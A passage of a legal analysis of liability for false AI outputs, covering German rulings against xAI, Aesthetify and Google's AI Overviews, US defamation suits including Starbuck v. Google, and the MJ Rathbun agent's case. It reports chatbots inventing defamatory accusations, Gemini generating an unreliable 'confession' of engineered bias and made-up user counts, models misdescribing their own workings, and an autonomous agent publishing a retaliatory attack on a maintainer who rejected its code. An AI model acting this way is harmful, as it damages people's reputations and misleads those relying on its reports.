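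The court then held that xAI was responsible for the post as operator of the account, and that it had in any event adopted the statement by presenting it there. Adoption (*sich zu eigen machen*) is an established rule in German law for deciding when a website operator is responsible for someone else's content. The Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, applied it to Google's search results in 2018, and the Munich judges who later ruled against Google quote the test in LG München I (2026). A party adopts content if a reasonable average user, considering all the circumstances, would judge that it has visibly taken responsibility for that content. Courts should be cautious about finding adoption.

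The Hamburg court neither set out this test nor explained how xAI met it. It could have argued that the caution protects websites that host other people's comments, whose writers remain answerable for them. Here, the user who prompted Grok had asked for a list but had not supplied the claim about Campact, so if the claim was not xAI's, nobody would be answerable for it.

It is hard to know how well the ruling would hold up in a contested case. Because the claim damaged Campact's reputation, xAI had to show that it was true. xAI had a chance to respond but offered nothing on that point, so the court treated the claim as untrue for the purposes of the proceedings. If xAI had mounted a determined defence, the court might have had to say more about adoption. Hogan Lovells' *Campact v. XAI* adds that the court could apply ordinary media law because Grok had made the statement in public. Those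 rules might have been harder to apply to the same statement in a private chat.

Heise later asked Grok about the injunction, and Grok answered, "As xAI's AI, I respect applicable law and adjust my responses accordingly". But the injunction is addressed to xAI, so the company pays the fine if the claim about Campact reappears, regardless of Grok's answer.

### A clinic answers for titles its doctors never had

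Aesthetify, a German company that offers cosmetic treatments, did offer a defence. Its managing directors are two doctors known as Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick, who star in the reality show *The Beauty Docs* (DLA Piper, 2026). In April 2025 someone asked the chatbot on the company's website whether the two were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, and it answered that they were. Asked further questions, it called them specialists in "aesthetic medicine" and "aesthetic treatments", titles that do not exist in Germany. Neither man had completed specialist training. Each answer ended with an offer of an appointment.

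The consumer association Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen sent Aesthetify a formal warning. Aesthetify switched the chatbot off at once, then added an instruction to answer neutrally whenever a question contained the German word for a medical specialist, and a filter to keep the word out of its answers. But it refused to pay the warning's €260 cost or to sign an undertaking to pay a penalty if the claims reappeared. Under German law, the danger of repetition normally persists until the party at fault signs such an undertaking, even if it has already fixed the problem. The association sued, and on May 12, 2026, the Higher Regional Court of Hamm ruled in its favour on every point.

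Aesthetify argued that the chatbot worked autonomously, by calculating probabilities, so no human had decided on any particular answer. It also said that an outside contractor had built the chatbot and trained it only on the company's web pages and FAQs, which contained no false titles. The court did not need to establish whether this was true. CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026) reports that Aesthetify would have been responsible even if the chatbot had received only correct data.

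The Hamm court applied unfair-competition law, which forbids misleading commercial conduct, and held that a company's conduct includes what it does through software. It relied on an earlier Federal Court of Justice case about a program that assembled contracts from customers' answers, where nobody at the company had looked at each contract either. The judges acknowledged that the program used passages written by people, whereas the chatbot might not, but did not think this changed the result. They treated the chatbot as a technical means of talking to customers, not as a third party whose misconduct Aesthetify had failed to prevent. Aesthetify was also legally responsible for its contractor.

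The court's best evidence that the company had control was that it fixed the problem after the complaint. If an instruction and a filter could stop the false titles then, the company could have added them earlier. This seems a little hard on a deployer that reacts quickly, because the fix is used as evidence against it, but a company that left the false titles online would hardly have fared better.

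If accurate source data were a defence, a deployer could escape liability for the very statements its model makes up. Aesthetify's chatbot gave inaccurate answers even though the company's web pages were accurate, and patients choosing a surgeon read those answers. The court added that the company would have lost even under a more lenient rule based on reasonable precautions, because anyone selling cosmetic procedures should expect questions about the doctors' qualifications. Similarly, a website for investors should probably expect questions about fines.

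The judges left open what would happen if a user had provoked the falsehood with a loaded question. A copyright ruling against OpenAI, LG München I's *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), suggests an answer. It held the model's operator responsible for outputs but accepted that control can pass to a user who provokes them.

DLA Piper takes the Aesthetify case as a sign that judges will apply the usual standards to chatbots and static web pages alike. The ruling was not final in June 2026. The Hamm court had given leave to appeal to the Federal Court of Justice because the attribution of a chatbot's false statements raised new legal questions.

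### The Munich publishers and Google

Unfair-competition law fits cases in which a business makes false claims about itself to attract customers. The haulage firm's complaint is closer to the one that two Munich publishers, one a subsidiary of the other, brought against Google.

On January 20, 2026, someone searched Google for the publishing house's name and *Betrugsmasche* ("scam"), a word that Google's autocomplete had suggested. An AI Overview, a summary that a model writes in response to a search, appeared above the usual links. It began with "Yes" and described the publisher as known for dubious business practices. It then listed features of the supposed scam, including subscription traps and frequent name changes, and ended with advice for victims. A search six days later produced a similar text. The model had confused the publishers with other companies. The first source it cited,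 a law firm's warning about one of those companies, did not mention the publishers.

The publishers' lawyers complained to Google by letter and email on February 2. Google replied the same day that it could not process complaints sent to that email address and referred them to an online form, which they completed. A search on February 10 still produced much the same text. On February 24 Google asked for more information. The overviews eventually changed to include a warning not to confuse the publisher with a dubious company mentioned in similar contexts.

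Google's main defence was that it ran a search engine. The Federal Court of Justice ruled in 2018 that a search engine operator need not check the pages in its results, and has to act only once somebody notifies it of an obvious violation. Google argued that the overview likewise displayed other people's information automatically, that it had not adopted this information, and that the publishers' complaints had not shown an obvious violation. It cited negative customer reviews in support of some of the claims. It also argued that there was no longer any danger of repetition, since the text had changed.

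On May 28, 2026, the court granted most of the injunction. It classed the overview as Google's own content, mainly because the text contained claims that appeared on none of the linked pages, including the connection with the other companies. The overview also gave an answer in its own words, with a confident "Yes", advice, and headings that appeared in none of the sources, instead of leaving the reader to find an answer in a list of links. This ruling goes further than the Hamburg order, which relied on adoption. Where the overview might have drawn on customer reviews, the Munich judges held that Google had at least adopted the complaints by rewording them.

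The court next reasoned that Google controlled the AI, because Google had introduced it and offered it to users, and only Google could influence its algorithms. Even so, Google may not have been able to predict the sentence, and Becker and Hill (2026), in *German Court holds search engine operator liable for "AI Overview"*, doubt that complete control over such a system is attainable. The court expected only that Google compare an overview with the pages on which it was based. Google could do this without contacting anyone outside the company, but had not done so even after the complaints. The comparison would have been easy here, since the first source was about somebody else.

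The 2018 rule also rested on the reasoning that nobody could find anything on the internet without search engines, and that a general duty to check every page might put them out of business. The Munich judges replied that people can search without AI Overviews. Many users may like the feature, they said, but the links alone already make the mass of data usable. Google claimed at the hearing that liability would make AI in search impossible, but offered no evidence.

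Finally, the court considered what would happen to the publishers if it accepted Google's position. They could not sue the owners of the linked pages, who had never made the accusations. If Google had to act only on obvious violations, a falsehood that took investigation to expose would leave the victim without a remedy against anyone. This argument is the most persuasive part of the judgment, at least for invented claims. It is weaker where an overview faithfully repeats somebody else's accusation, because the victim can then pursue the original source.

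Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, finds the falsehood ordinary but the theory of liability unusual. The law firm TCI Law, in *Google Is Liable for AI-Generated Summaries*, also calls the result surprising at first sight, since German courts normally give search engines and hosts a chance to remove unlawful material before holding them liable. The firm accepts that Google's AI is not a third party, but worries that a company could avoid most such lawsuits by stopping its model from generating anything negative about anyone. A user who asked whether a suspicious email was a fraud would then get no useful answer.

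#### Why the AI label did not help

The overview was headed "Overview with AI", and Google argued that sensible users know not to trust such text blindly and can check it against the links. The judges accepted that users might be able to check, but German press law protects people from false headlines even when the article corrects them, because many readers see only the front page. The overview was complete in itself and nothing in it indicated that it might be unreliable, so users had no particular reason to look further. The judges added that the summary would lose much of the usefulness Google claimed for it if everyone had to verify it link by link.

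Aesthetify had made a similar argument, which the Hamm court also rejected. The court knew of no general rule that consumers distrust chatbots. It thought many consumers trust a computer more than a person, and observed that Aesthetify would probably not have installed a chatbot if it expected customers to disbelieve it.

A clearer disclaimer might have helped Google more than its heading did. TCI Law reports that AI Overviews now end with the line "AI responses may include mistakes" in small grey type, and that it is unclear from the judgment whether this line was there in January. The firm doubts that such an inconspicuous notice would be enough. A general warning that some answers are wrong also would not help a bookshop judge whether the publisher it deals with runs a scam. A label that only identifies text as AI-generated, which EU law requires in some circumstances, would help even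 less.

#### Google's own words, but nobody's opinion

Some of the overview's statements were opinions under German law, including the opening claim that the publisher was known for dubious practices. Opinions have strong constitutional protection, even when unreasonable. The court weighed Google's freedom of expression against the publishers' reputation, but gave that freedom less weight than usual because the opinion came from an algorithm and not from the conviction of anyone at Google. The opinion also rested on a false connection with other companies.

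The words counted as Google's own when the publishers wanted them stopped, but not when Google wanted to defend them. These findings are consistent because a company can owe a correction for a statement without believing it, as with Grok's two notes of January 2026.

The court refused to ban two of the statements the publishers challenged. One was a claim that they worked with a debt collector. It was not damaging enough to put the burden of proof on Google, and the publishers had not shown that it was false. The other statement appeared in neither overview, and readers could at most have inferred it. Google had to pay 80% of the court costs.

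#### How far the ruling reaches

The court did not have to decide whether Google would have been liable before anyone complained, because the publishers had complained twice. It thought that a duty to check might begin only with a complaint, but it ruled out limiting the duty to obvious violations. All three German claimants asked the courts to stop a statement, which does not require proof of fault. A claimant seeking damages for a lost contract would normally also have to show intent or negligence.

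Other courts have ruled for Google. In September 2025 the Frankfurt Regional Court accepted in principle that a false AI Overview could be unlawful, but dismissed the claim because the summary was not false, according to PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich*. Four days after the Munich judgment, a Berlin court rejected a perfume brand's trademark claim over AI Overviews that recommended cheaper "scent twins" of its products. SKW Schwarz's *When AI Answers Are No Longer Privileged* (2026) explains that those texts stayed close to the ordinary search results and backed each statement with a link, so users would see them as a form of search and not as Google's own advertising. Trademark law differs from the law of reputation, but the comparison suggests that an operator is safer when its model adds nothing to its sources.

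Google announced in June that it would appeal, as Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026) reported on June 12. Ferra.ru's *Google обжалует решение суда ФРГ по ошибкам в ИИ-ответах* (2026), drawing on Reuters, reports that Google called the ruling wrong and said most overviews are accurate, but conceded that some lose context or misread the web. On July 9, Becker and Hill still wrote only that Google had indicated it would appeal. The judgment is provisional, and full proceedings would follow unless Google accepted it as final. American defamation law, under which Robby Starbuck has sued Google, also raises the question of what the company knew.

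### Passing the loss between deployer and developer

xAI and Google ran their own models, so a claimant did not have to choose between developer and deployer. Aesthetify had hired a contractor, and many deployers rent a model from one company and have a second build the chatbot. The court's judgment then settles only who answers to the outsider. Contracts decide who finally pays.

Developers' standard terms for business customers typically make the customer responsible for checking the output, exclude any guarantee of its accuracy, and cap the developer's liability at something like a year's fees. Many also contain indemnities, which are promises to reimburse another party for a loss. Developers commonly indemnify customers against copyright claims over a model's output, but are less willing to do so for false statements. The customer may also have to indemnify the developer against claims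 arising from the customer's own product.

Suppose the investors' website bought its chatbot from a small software firm, which had built it on a developer's model. The website leaves the false post about the fine online for three weeks after the haulage firm complains, and a customer cancels a contract with the haulage firm. A court orders the website to pay €40,000 in damages, and legal costs add another €10,000. The software firm has agreed to indemnify the website for false answers, but only up to a year's fees, or €12,000. It pays that sum and tries to recover it from the developer, whose indemnity covers only copyright claims. Of the €50,000, the website therefore pays €38,000, the software firm €12,000 and the developer nothing.

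Much of this seems fair, because the website ignored a complaint for three weeks. But the software firm pays €12,000 for an error it may have been unable to prevent. The developer could train the model to admit when it has not checked something, but these contracts give it no financial reason to do so. It may have other reasons, such as keeping its customers. A large bank could perhaps negotiate better terms, but a website for small investors will probably have to accept the standard ones. German courts review standard terms, even between businesses, and may refuse to enforce a clause that is unreasonably one-sided.

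These terms do not bind the haulage firm, which never agreed to them. It can sue the website without reading any of the contracts, and the website cannot tell it to sue the software firm instead. If the website is insolvent, however, the capped indemnity may be its only asset of value, and the haulage firm would have to share that with the other creditors or try to sue the software firm or the developer directly.

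An indemnity also provides only money. The injunctions in the German cases required the deployer to stop a statement from appearing, which a payment can't do. The deployer may need the developer's help to comply, so a sensible contract would cover who pays, how quickly the developer must investigate a reported falsehood, and which logs it must keep.

Product liability, by contrast, lets an injured person claim compensation directly from the manufacturer. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies place on the market after December 9, 2026. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product and does not require proof of negligence. The maker of a defective component can also be liable, which might include the developer of a model inside somebody else's chatbot. No contract can limit the injured person's claim.

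This will make little difference for most false statements. Only natural persons can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised harm to mental health), damage to property and loss of data, not for purely financial loss. The haulage firm could not claim, because it is a company and its loss of business is purely financial. A European passenger in Moffatt's position could not claim either, because that loss would also be purely financial.

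The directive does not settle whether a developer would be liable to someone hurt by following a chatbot's false medical advice. Its recitals, which explain its purpose, state that information is not a product. In 2021, under the previous directive, the EU's Court of Justice rejected a claim by a reader of an Austrian newspaper whose health column had recommended leaving grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. The court held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. A developer would compare its model's answer to that column. The injured user would reply that the newspaper only printed a columnist's mistake, whereas the software itself produced the chatbot's.

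## Starbuck v. Google: whose state of mind counts, and whether a chatbot's confession is evidence

The German courts could order a company to stop a statement without asking what anyone there knew, but a public figure who sues for defamation in the United States has to prove what somebody knew. Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist and filmmaker, sued Google in Delaware on October 22, 2025, over false claims its models generated about him, including that he had been accused of raping a minor and had shot a man in a parking lot. He is seeking $15 million, according to PPC Land's *Activist sues Google over AI-generated false claims in second tech lawsuit*. To show what Google knew, Starbuck relies partly on output in which Google's chatbot described the falsehoods as deliberate.

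### Actual malice and the people responsible for a publication

Judge Adams lists five elements of defamation under Delaware law in *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026). The statement must be defamatory, the defendant must have published it to a third party, it must refer to the plaintiff, the third party must understand its defamatory character, and there must be an injury. Telling one other person is enough to publish a statement in this sense, but a chatbot's false statement about a man doesn't count as published if only he reads it.

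A public figure also has to prove "actual malice", which means that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. The term doesn't refer to spite. The proof at trial must be clear and convincing, a higher standard than the usual balance of probabilities. Private plaintiffs can generally recover for a careless falsehood, so the haulage firm from the earlier example would probably have an easier case than Starbuck.

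When the defendant is an organisation, the plaintiff must show that the people in it who were responsible for the publication had this state of mind. The rule comes from *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), which introduced actual malice. The newspaper had printed an advertisement containing errors about events in Alabama, and news stories in its own files would have exposed some of them. The Supreme Court held that the files did not prove the paper "knew", because the people who handled the advertisement might never have looked at them. Like those files, a model's training data may contain everything needed to refute a claim even if nobody at the developer has thought about that claim.

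A lawyer suing a newspaper can question the reporter and the editor under oath. But nobody at Google composed the sentence about the shooting, and probably nobody there saw it before a user did. The model's own "knowledge", even if it has any, can't substitute for theirs, because the legal test concerns the defendant's state of mind. A plaintiff therefore has to look for guilty knowledge either in the people who built and released the model, before it produced the sentence, or in those who received a complaint and left the model running. A Georgia court had already dealt with a claim about what a model's builders knew before release.

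### Walters v. OpenAI

In 2023 Fred Riehl, a journalist, asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group on whose board he sat. ChatGPT generated a summary in which the plaintiffs accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling the foundation's money. According to Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age*, he was not a party to the suit and had never faced such an accusation. Walters sued OpenAI that June. The Georgia court refused to dismiss the case and gave no reasons, but it ruled for OpenAI on May 19, 2025, after the two sides had exchanged evidence.

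Riehl was especially unlikely to be misled by ChatGPT's statements about Walters. Goldman's *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* recounts that Riehl already knew ChatGPT made things up, had seen OpenAI's warnings, and established within 90 minutes that it had done so again. The conversation also included warnings from ChatGPT that it could not open the link to the complaint and had no information from the period when the complaint was filed.

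The court decided the first issue on these facts. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025) explains that under Georgia law, a statement is defamatory only if someone could reasonably understand it as describing "actual facts" about the plaintiff. The court held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position could not have understood the output that way, and added that Riehl himself had not believed it.

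OpenAI also won on fault. Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent to release a product it knew would produce falsehoods. The court replied that this would make OpenAI liable for every error, however careful it had been, and that Walters had offered no evidence of what a reasonable publisher in its position would have done. The court also found that Walters was a public figure and that OpenAI had not acted with actual malice. OpenAI's expert had testified that the company's efforts to reduce errors led the industry, and Walters called nobody to contradict this. Walters had also conceded at his deposition that the false summary had done him no actual damage.

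Other companies would most like to rely on the part of the ruling about OpenAI's warnings. Walters had objected, in a brief quoted by Law360's *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit*, that OpenAI was like "the neighborhood gossip" who admits that a story may be untrue and then tells it. Goldman, a law professor who thought the lawsuit was terrible, nonetheless says that if such disclaimers are enough to defeat liability, nobody can win a case of this kind. According to a commentary from AEI, a Washington think tank, one benefit of the ruling is that it gives companies a reason to be open about their products' faults.

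The Walters decision can be read more narrowly. Riehl had received warnings about the specific document he was asking about, while most readers see only a general notice that the chatbot may make mistakes. He was also the only reader Walters could point to, and he had checked what the chatbot told him.

### The 22 outputs and Google's motion to dismiss

Starbuck's case involves more outputs, and he says that people believed some of them. *Complaint* (Starbuck, 2025) lists 22 false statements from August 14 to October 17, 2025. Most of the August ones came from Gemma, a model that Google offers to developers, and most of the later ones from Gemini, its main chatbot. They included invented accusations of sexual assault, an invented criminal record, and a claim that Starbuck was at the Capitol riot on January 6, 2021, although he was in Tennessee that day. The models also cited invented newspaper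 articles, some attributed to real journalists. Google has not argued that any of the 22 statements is true.

Starbuck had complained well before August 2025. In December 2023 he posted on X about false claims from Bard, Gemini's predecessor, and tagged Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. A Google employee, Carla Sonnenberg, asked him for details. He posted again in February 2024, and two days later Sonnenberg emailed him that she had tried to help and had just resigned. His lawyers wrote to Google on July 31 and August 12, 2025, and Google's legal support team confirmed receiving the letters. The first of the 22 outputs appeared two days after the second letter.

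On July 24, 2026, Adams denied Google's motion to dismiss the suit. At this stage, a Delaware judge assumes that the complaint's factual claims are true and asks only whether the plaintiff could conceivably win, a lower standard than the federal requirement that a claim be plausible. Adams did not decide whether Google was liable, and wrote that the opinion expressed no agreement with Starbuck's version of events. Google had assumed, for this motion only, that an AI output can be defamatory. Adams took no position on that question, and Google can still contest it.

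Google argued in its motion that Starbuck had not shown publication, actual malice, or the kind of damage required in Tennessee, where he lives.

Google objected on the element of publication that Starbuck had not identified who received the statements or in what circumstances. The complaint mentions a woman whose mothers' group had read about assault accusations in a biography generated by Google's AI, and a stranger who believed from the same kind of source that Starbuck had been at the riot. Adams held that Starbuck did not yet have to name the recipients. Google also cited *Walters*, but the court in that case had ruled after seeing the evidence, and Delaware law does not require a reader to have believed the statement. Google's disclaimers did not help either, because Adams had no record of their wording or of which users had seen them.

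Google's other argument about publication is that Starbuck "himself elicited at least some" of the answers, according to its motion as quoted by Mind Matters (2025). A Google spokesman also said publicly that a creative enough user can get a chatbot to produce something misleading. Who typed the prompts could matter a great deal later, because if Starbuck or his lawyers prompted most of the 22 outputs while gathering evidence, those outputs may have had no outside reader. The complaint attributes the August 15 queries to a third party but does not say who typed the queries on most of the other dates.

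Adams let the claim of actual malice proceed partly because it was possible that the lawyers' letters had identified the same falsehoods and reached people who were responsible for the models' outputs and could have acted but did not. Adams had not seen the letters, since neither side had attached them. Google replied that the letters had gone to its legal department and not to engineers. Adams answered that hardly any case law explains how to trace knowledge to the right people when a machine has produced the statement, and that managing such a system is a team effort that might include the legal department.

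This reasoning is generous to Starbuck, but it suggests the most workable version of his case. A company that receives a list of falsehoods and leaves them up is in much the same position as an editor who reprints a story after seeing the correction. The case is harder if the letters complained of one invented accuser and the model then produced another. Someone who knows that a model is unreliable about Starbuck does not necessarily know that its next sentence about him is false, though ignoring the pattern might count as recklessness.

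Gemma also invented a rape accusation against Senator Marsha Blackburn, who has argued that Google could have prevented such outputs. She wrote to the company that Gemini did not repeat the accusation when asked the same question, and rejected Google's distinction between consumer products and developer models. The difference between the two models' answers is decent evidence of carelessness but weaker evidence of what anyone at Google knew, and public figures have to prove knowledge or recklessness.

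Adams quickly rejected the argument about damages. Delaware presumes that some kinds of defamatory accusation cause harm. Tennessee does not, but its courts accept emotional distress as an injury. Starbuck, who has received death threats, said he feared that someone who believed the accusations would attack his family. Adams found that enough under either state's law.

### The two "admissions"

According to the complaint, which doesn't reproduce the prompt, Gemini generated text about itself on September 9, 2025. The text stated that Gemini had a "specific and dangerous tendency to fabricate information" about Starbuck and called this "a deliberate, engineered bias" against people Google's executives disagreed with politically. It also stated that "approximately 2,843,917 unique users" had received false information about him. A later passage stated that Google wanted to silence a critic,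 and was framed as a disclosure made in the hope of holding the guilty to account.

Starbuck uses the number to show publication and the bias to show actual malice. Google's lawyers pointed out that he is asking the court to believe the model here, although most of his complaint alleges that it constantly produces falsehoods about him. They also suggested that manipulative prompts had produced the confession.

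Adams declined to disregard either statement. Rejecting the number would mean assuming that the model never generated anything true, an inference a judge may not draw against the plaintiff at this stage. Adams considered it "at least possible" that Google's AI kept track of its users, had counted correctly and had not been manipulated. Adams also would not rule out that the system could "review and understand its own programming and design" and had accurately reported its bias. Adams called the theory sensational and left it for re-examination after discovery, when each side must hand over its documents.

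Adams inferred from the figure of 2.8 million users that third parties had received the 22 outputs generally. The two people who had approached Starbuck had read about sexual assault and the riot, not about the shooting, so without that figure his case might have been smaller at this stage. The confession of bias was less important because the lawyers' letters were another possible basis for actual malice.

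The complaint itself gives reasons to distrust both. In 2023, when Starbuck asked Bard whether it had lied about him, it generated a reply that Google had "acknowledged the error and apologized to Starbuck". According to the complaint, Google never did. On August 14, 2025, Gemma generated the words "I fabricated that information" in a retraction of one set of accusations, then attributed a different set to the same fictional women. One paragraph of the complaint also presents the figure of 2,843,917 as the total on the day of filing, October 22, but the figure appears among the statements from September 9, and the false outputs had continued in between.

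The missing prompt also matters, because a chatbot asked to explain an error might produce a very different confession from one asked to write as a whistleblower. Users similarly obtained both a remorseful and a defiant note from Grok. Starbuck may have asked a neutral question, and discovery should show whether he did.

Before the ruling, Eugene Volokh, a law professor who has written at length about AI and libel, objected to treating the chatbot's supposed admissions as evidence. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Conservative Activist Robby Starbuck Alleges Massive Defamation by Google AI*, he called them "red herrings" and doubted that a chatbot's statements about the facts or the law are evidence of either. He thought the rest of the complaint could support liability if Starbuck proved it, especially the claim that Google's staff knew of the falsehoods and let them continue.

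Volokh and Adams do not directly contradict each other, because a complaint can contain allegations that would never reach a jury. But Volokh's objection still weakens the ruling. Delaware judges need not draw unreasonable inferences, even at the pleading stage, and a chatbot's statement about its maker's motives is weak evidence of them. Adams could have reached nearly the same result by relying on the letters and the two readers.

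### A chatbot's confession under the rules of evidence

To get past the next stage, Starbuck will need admissible evidence. Courts generally exclude hearsay, an out-of-court statement used to prove that what it asserts is true. This rule may be a problem for the confession, which helps Starbuck only if it is accurate. It does not exclude the false biographies, because he offers them only to show that Google's models produced them.

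The hearsay rule has a large exception for an opponent's own words. Federal Rule of Evidence 801(d)(2), which Delaware's rules broadly follow, admits statements that the opposing party made or adopted, and statements by its agents and employees about matters within their jobs. If a Google engineer had written in a work email that the team had tuned Gemini against Starbuck, a jury could probably read it. The engineer would not need first-hand knowledge of the tuning.

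Starbuck's lawyers could argue that Gemini is in the same position, either as Google's agent or because its statements are Google's own. The argument has some appeal, because it seems odd that a company must answer for its chatbot's claims about strangers, as the German courts held, but can disown the chatbot's claims about itself. But the federal rule defines a statement as something a *person* asserts, and judges have taken that word seriously. In *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado* (2015), a federal appeals court held that a marker Google Earth had automatically placed on a map was not hearsay, because no person had made the assertion.

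Stretching the exception would also be unwise. Making a company answer for a false biography protects the person it describes. But treating a chatbot's confession as the company's own would let a jury find the company liable based on text that nobody there wrote or approved, without any proof that the model had access to information about what it was describing.

If the confession is not a person's statement, a court would have to treat it as machine output and ask whether the machine is reliable. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) takes this view of AI generally, because the remedy for hearsay is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine an AI process. Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9) already lets a party authenticate such output by describing the system and showing that it produces accurate results. According to *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal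 Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, critics complain that this confuses authenticity with reliability. The two need separating because a complete log could prove that Gemini generated every word of the confession without giving a court any reason to believe it.

The committee has also proposed Rule 707, which covers AI output that a party presents without an expert but that would count as expert testimony if it came from a human witness. The party would have to show that the output rests on sufficient data and reliable methods, and that the system applied those methods reliably to the case. Public comment ran until February 2026, and in May the committee decided not to send the rule forward yet. Its new draft would require advance notice to the other side and, except in unusual circumstances, an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions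 for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* reports that the committee also scheduled a symposium for October 2026 on whether such a rule is needed. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that no version could take effect for more than three years.

Even then, the rule would bind federal courts and not the Delaware court hearing Starbuck's case, but it is still a sensible test for the confession. Although his lawsuit is about how unreliable Gemini is, Starbuck would need an expert willing to testify that Gemini's statements about why Google trained it as it did are reliable.

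### What models can report about their own workings

Adams assumed only that a model might be able to examine its own design. Researchers have begun to test a similar ability. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic described the best-known experiment in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025). Lindsey recorded the pattern of internal activity that accompanied a concept, such as text in capital letters, then added that pattern to the model's activity during an unrelated conversation and asked whether the model noticed an injected thought. Since Lindsey had planted the concept, the right answer was known.

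Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best models in the test, detected and named the concept in about 20% of trials when the pattern was injected at the strength and place in the network that worked best. It almost never reported an injected thought when there was none, so its successes were not lucky guesses. Lindsey warned, however, that other details in the model's answers might be invented.

In *Feeling the Strength but Not the Source* (2025), Hahami and colleagues repeated the experiment on a much smaller open model, Llama 3.1 8B. They also got a 20% success rate, but performance collapsed when they changed the task, for example by asking the model to pick the concept from a list. The model was better at judging how strong the injected pattern was, choosing correctly among four levels up to 70% of the time, compared with 25% by chance.

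Other research gives Starbuck's theory some support. In *Tell Me About Yourself* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained models on examples of a behaviour, such as consistently choosing the riskier of two options, without ever describing it. The models then described themselves as inclined to take risks. Others, trained to write insecure computer code, wrote "I write insecure code." So a model that somebody had tuned to disparage conservatives might conceivably describe that tendency accurately.

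Models can also give a convincing account of a process that never took place. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the rough size of the answer while another worked out its last digit. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described the method taught in schools, adding the digits and carrying the one. It had presumably learned that explanation from people.

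None of these studies tested Gemini, and newer models may do better. But the confession includes claims that even perfect introspection could not support. A model with full access to its own workings might detect a tendency to disparage Starbuck, but not whether an executive wanted that tendency or careless training caused it, because either could produce the same network. The number of users is not stored in the network. Gemini could have reported it only if Google had given the model access to usage records, and those records would be much better evidence than the chatbot's statement.

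Starbuck can now ask for them, as well as for the instructions given to the people who trained the models and for messages about his complaints. If Google did engineer a bias, somebody probably wrote about it, and that person can testify.

### Why Section 230 may not cover generated text

Google did not use Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 in this motion, though American internet companies usually have it as a defence. Section 230 bars courts from treating a website as the publisher of information "provided by another information content provider", so someone defamed in a social network post can generally sue the user who wrote it but not the network. The Act defines a content provider as anyone responsible, even in part, for creating or developing the information.

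A company whose model invents an accusation seems to fall under that definition. The articles Gemini cited against Starbuck did not exist, so there is no other author to sue. The summary of the Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?* (2026), a discussion between Volokh and law professor Jane Bambauer, states that Section 230 offers no protection for AI-generated content.

The defence has more force when a model stays close to its sources. In *O'Kroley v. Fastcase* (2016), a federal appeals court protected Google after a search result joined extracts from two adjacent court cases, placing a man's name beside a reference to indecency with a child. Google had shortened and displayed other people's text without adding to it. A company could argue that a model that faithfully summarises a defamatory article does much the same thing, and that the user's prompt also contributes to the output. That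 reasoning is harder to extend to a sentence that appears in none of the sources.

### Wolf River Electric v. Google

A pending case in Minnesota concerns such a sentence. Wolf River Electric, a solar panel installer, noticed in late 2024 that customers were cancelling contracts. PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims* reports that former customers said they had searched Google and read that the company had settled a lawsuit with the state's attorney general over deceptive sales practices. The attorney general had never sued the company. Wolf River's complaint alleges that Google's AI Overviews cited many sources for such claims, none of which contained the information.

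Wolf River sued in March 2025. Unlike Walters, it has evidence of loss, including a customer who cancelled a $150,000 contract despite the chief executive's assurances. In a letter served with the complaint, it put its 2024 damages at $24.7 million, and by June it estimated the total at $110 million to $210 million. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026) considers the case considerably stronger than earlier ones, partly because Wolf River appears not to be a public figure. If it isn't one, it may not have to prove what any particular person at Google knew.

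The plaintiff would still have to prove carelessness, and *Walters* suggests that it should bring evidence of what a careful company would have done. A careful company might, for example, have compared an overview with the pages it cites, as the Munich court expected Google to do.

The parties first fought over which court would hear the case. Google moved it to federal court on June 9, 2025, but the deadline for doing so was 30 days after Google could tell that more than $75,000 was at stake. On January 9, 2026, Judge Jeffrey Bryan held that Google could tell this in March 2025 from the letter demanding $24.7 million, so it had missed the deadline. He sent the case back to Minnesota state court.

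## The MJ Rathbun agent: an attack published without a named person behind it

Unlike Starbuck and Wolf River Electric, Scott Shambaugh did not know whom to sue. Shambaugh is an engineer and a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a free charting library for the Python programming language. In February 2026 he rejected a code change from an AI agent called MJ Rathbun, and the agent published an article accusing him of prejudice. About a week later the agent's deployer came forward anonymously.

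### The rejected code and the article

The agent used an account on GitHub, a website where programmers store and discuss code. Matplotlib's maintainers had posted an idea for a small speed improvement there and labelled it a "good first issue", meaning a task for newcomers. The agent submitted a change that, by its own measurement, cut the time for one operation from 20.63 to 13.18 microseconds. Shambaugh closed the submission because the task was meant for human contributors.

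In his four-post blog series *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh explains that he had spent longer describing the task than writing the code would have taken, so that a beginner could learn from it. Matplotlib also requires a human in the loop for new code, to limit the work for its volunteers. The maintainers later decided that the improvement was too fragile and varied too much between machines to be worth making, so they would have rejected it from a person as well.

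The agent then looked up Shambaugh's past contributions and published an article of about 1,100 words on its blog. Its comment under the closed submission, reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), linked to the article and ended, "Judge the code, not the coder. Your prejudice is hurting matplotlib."

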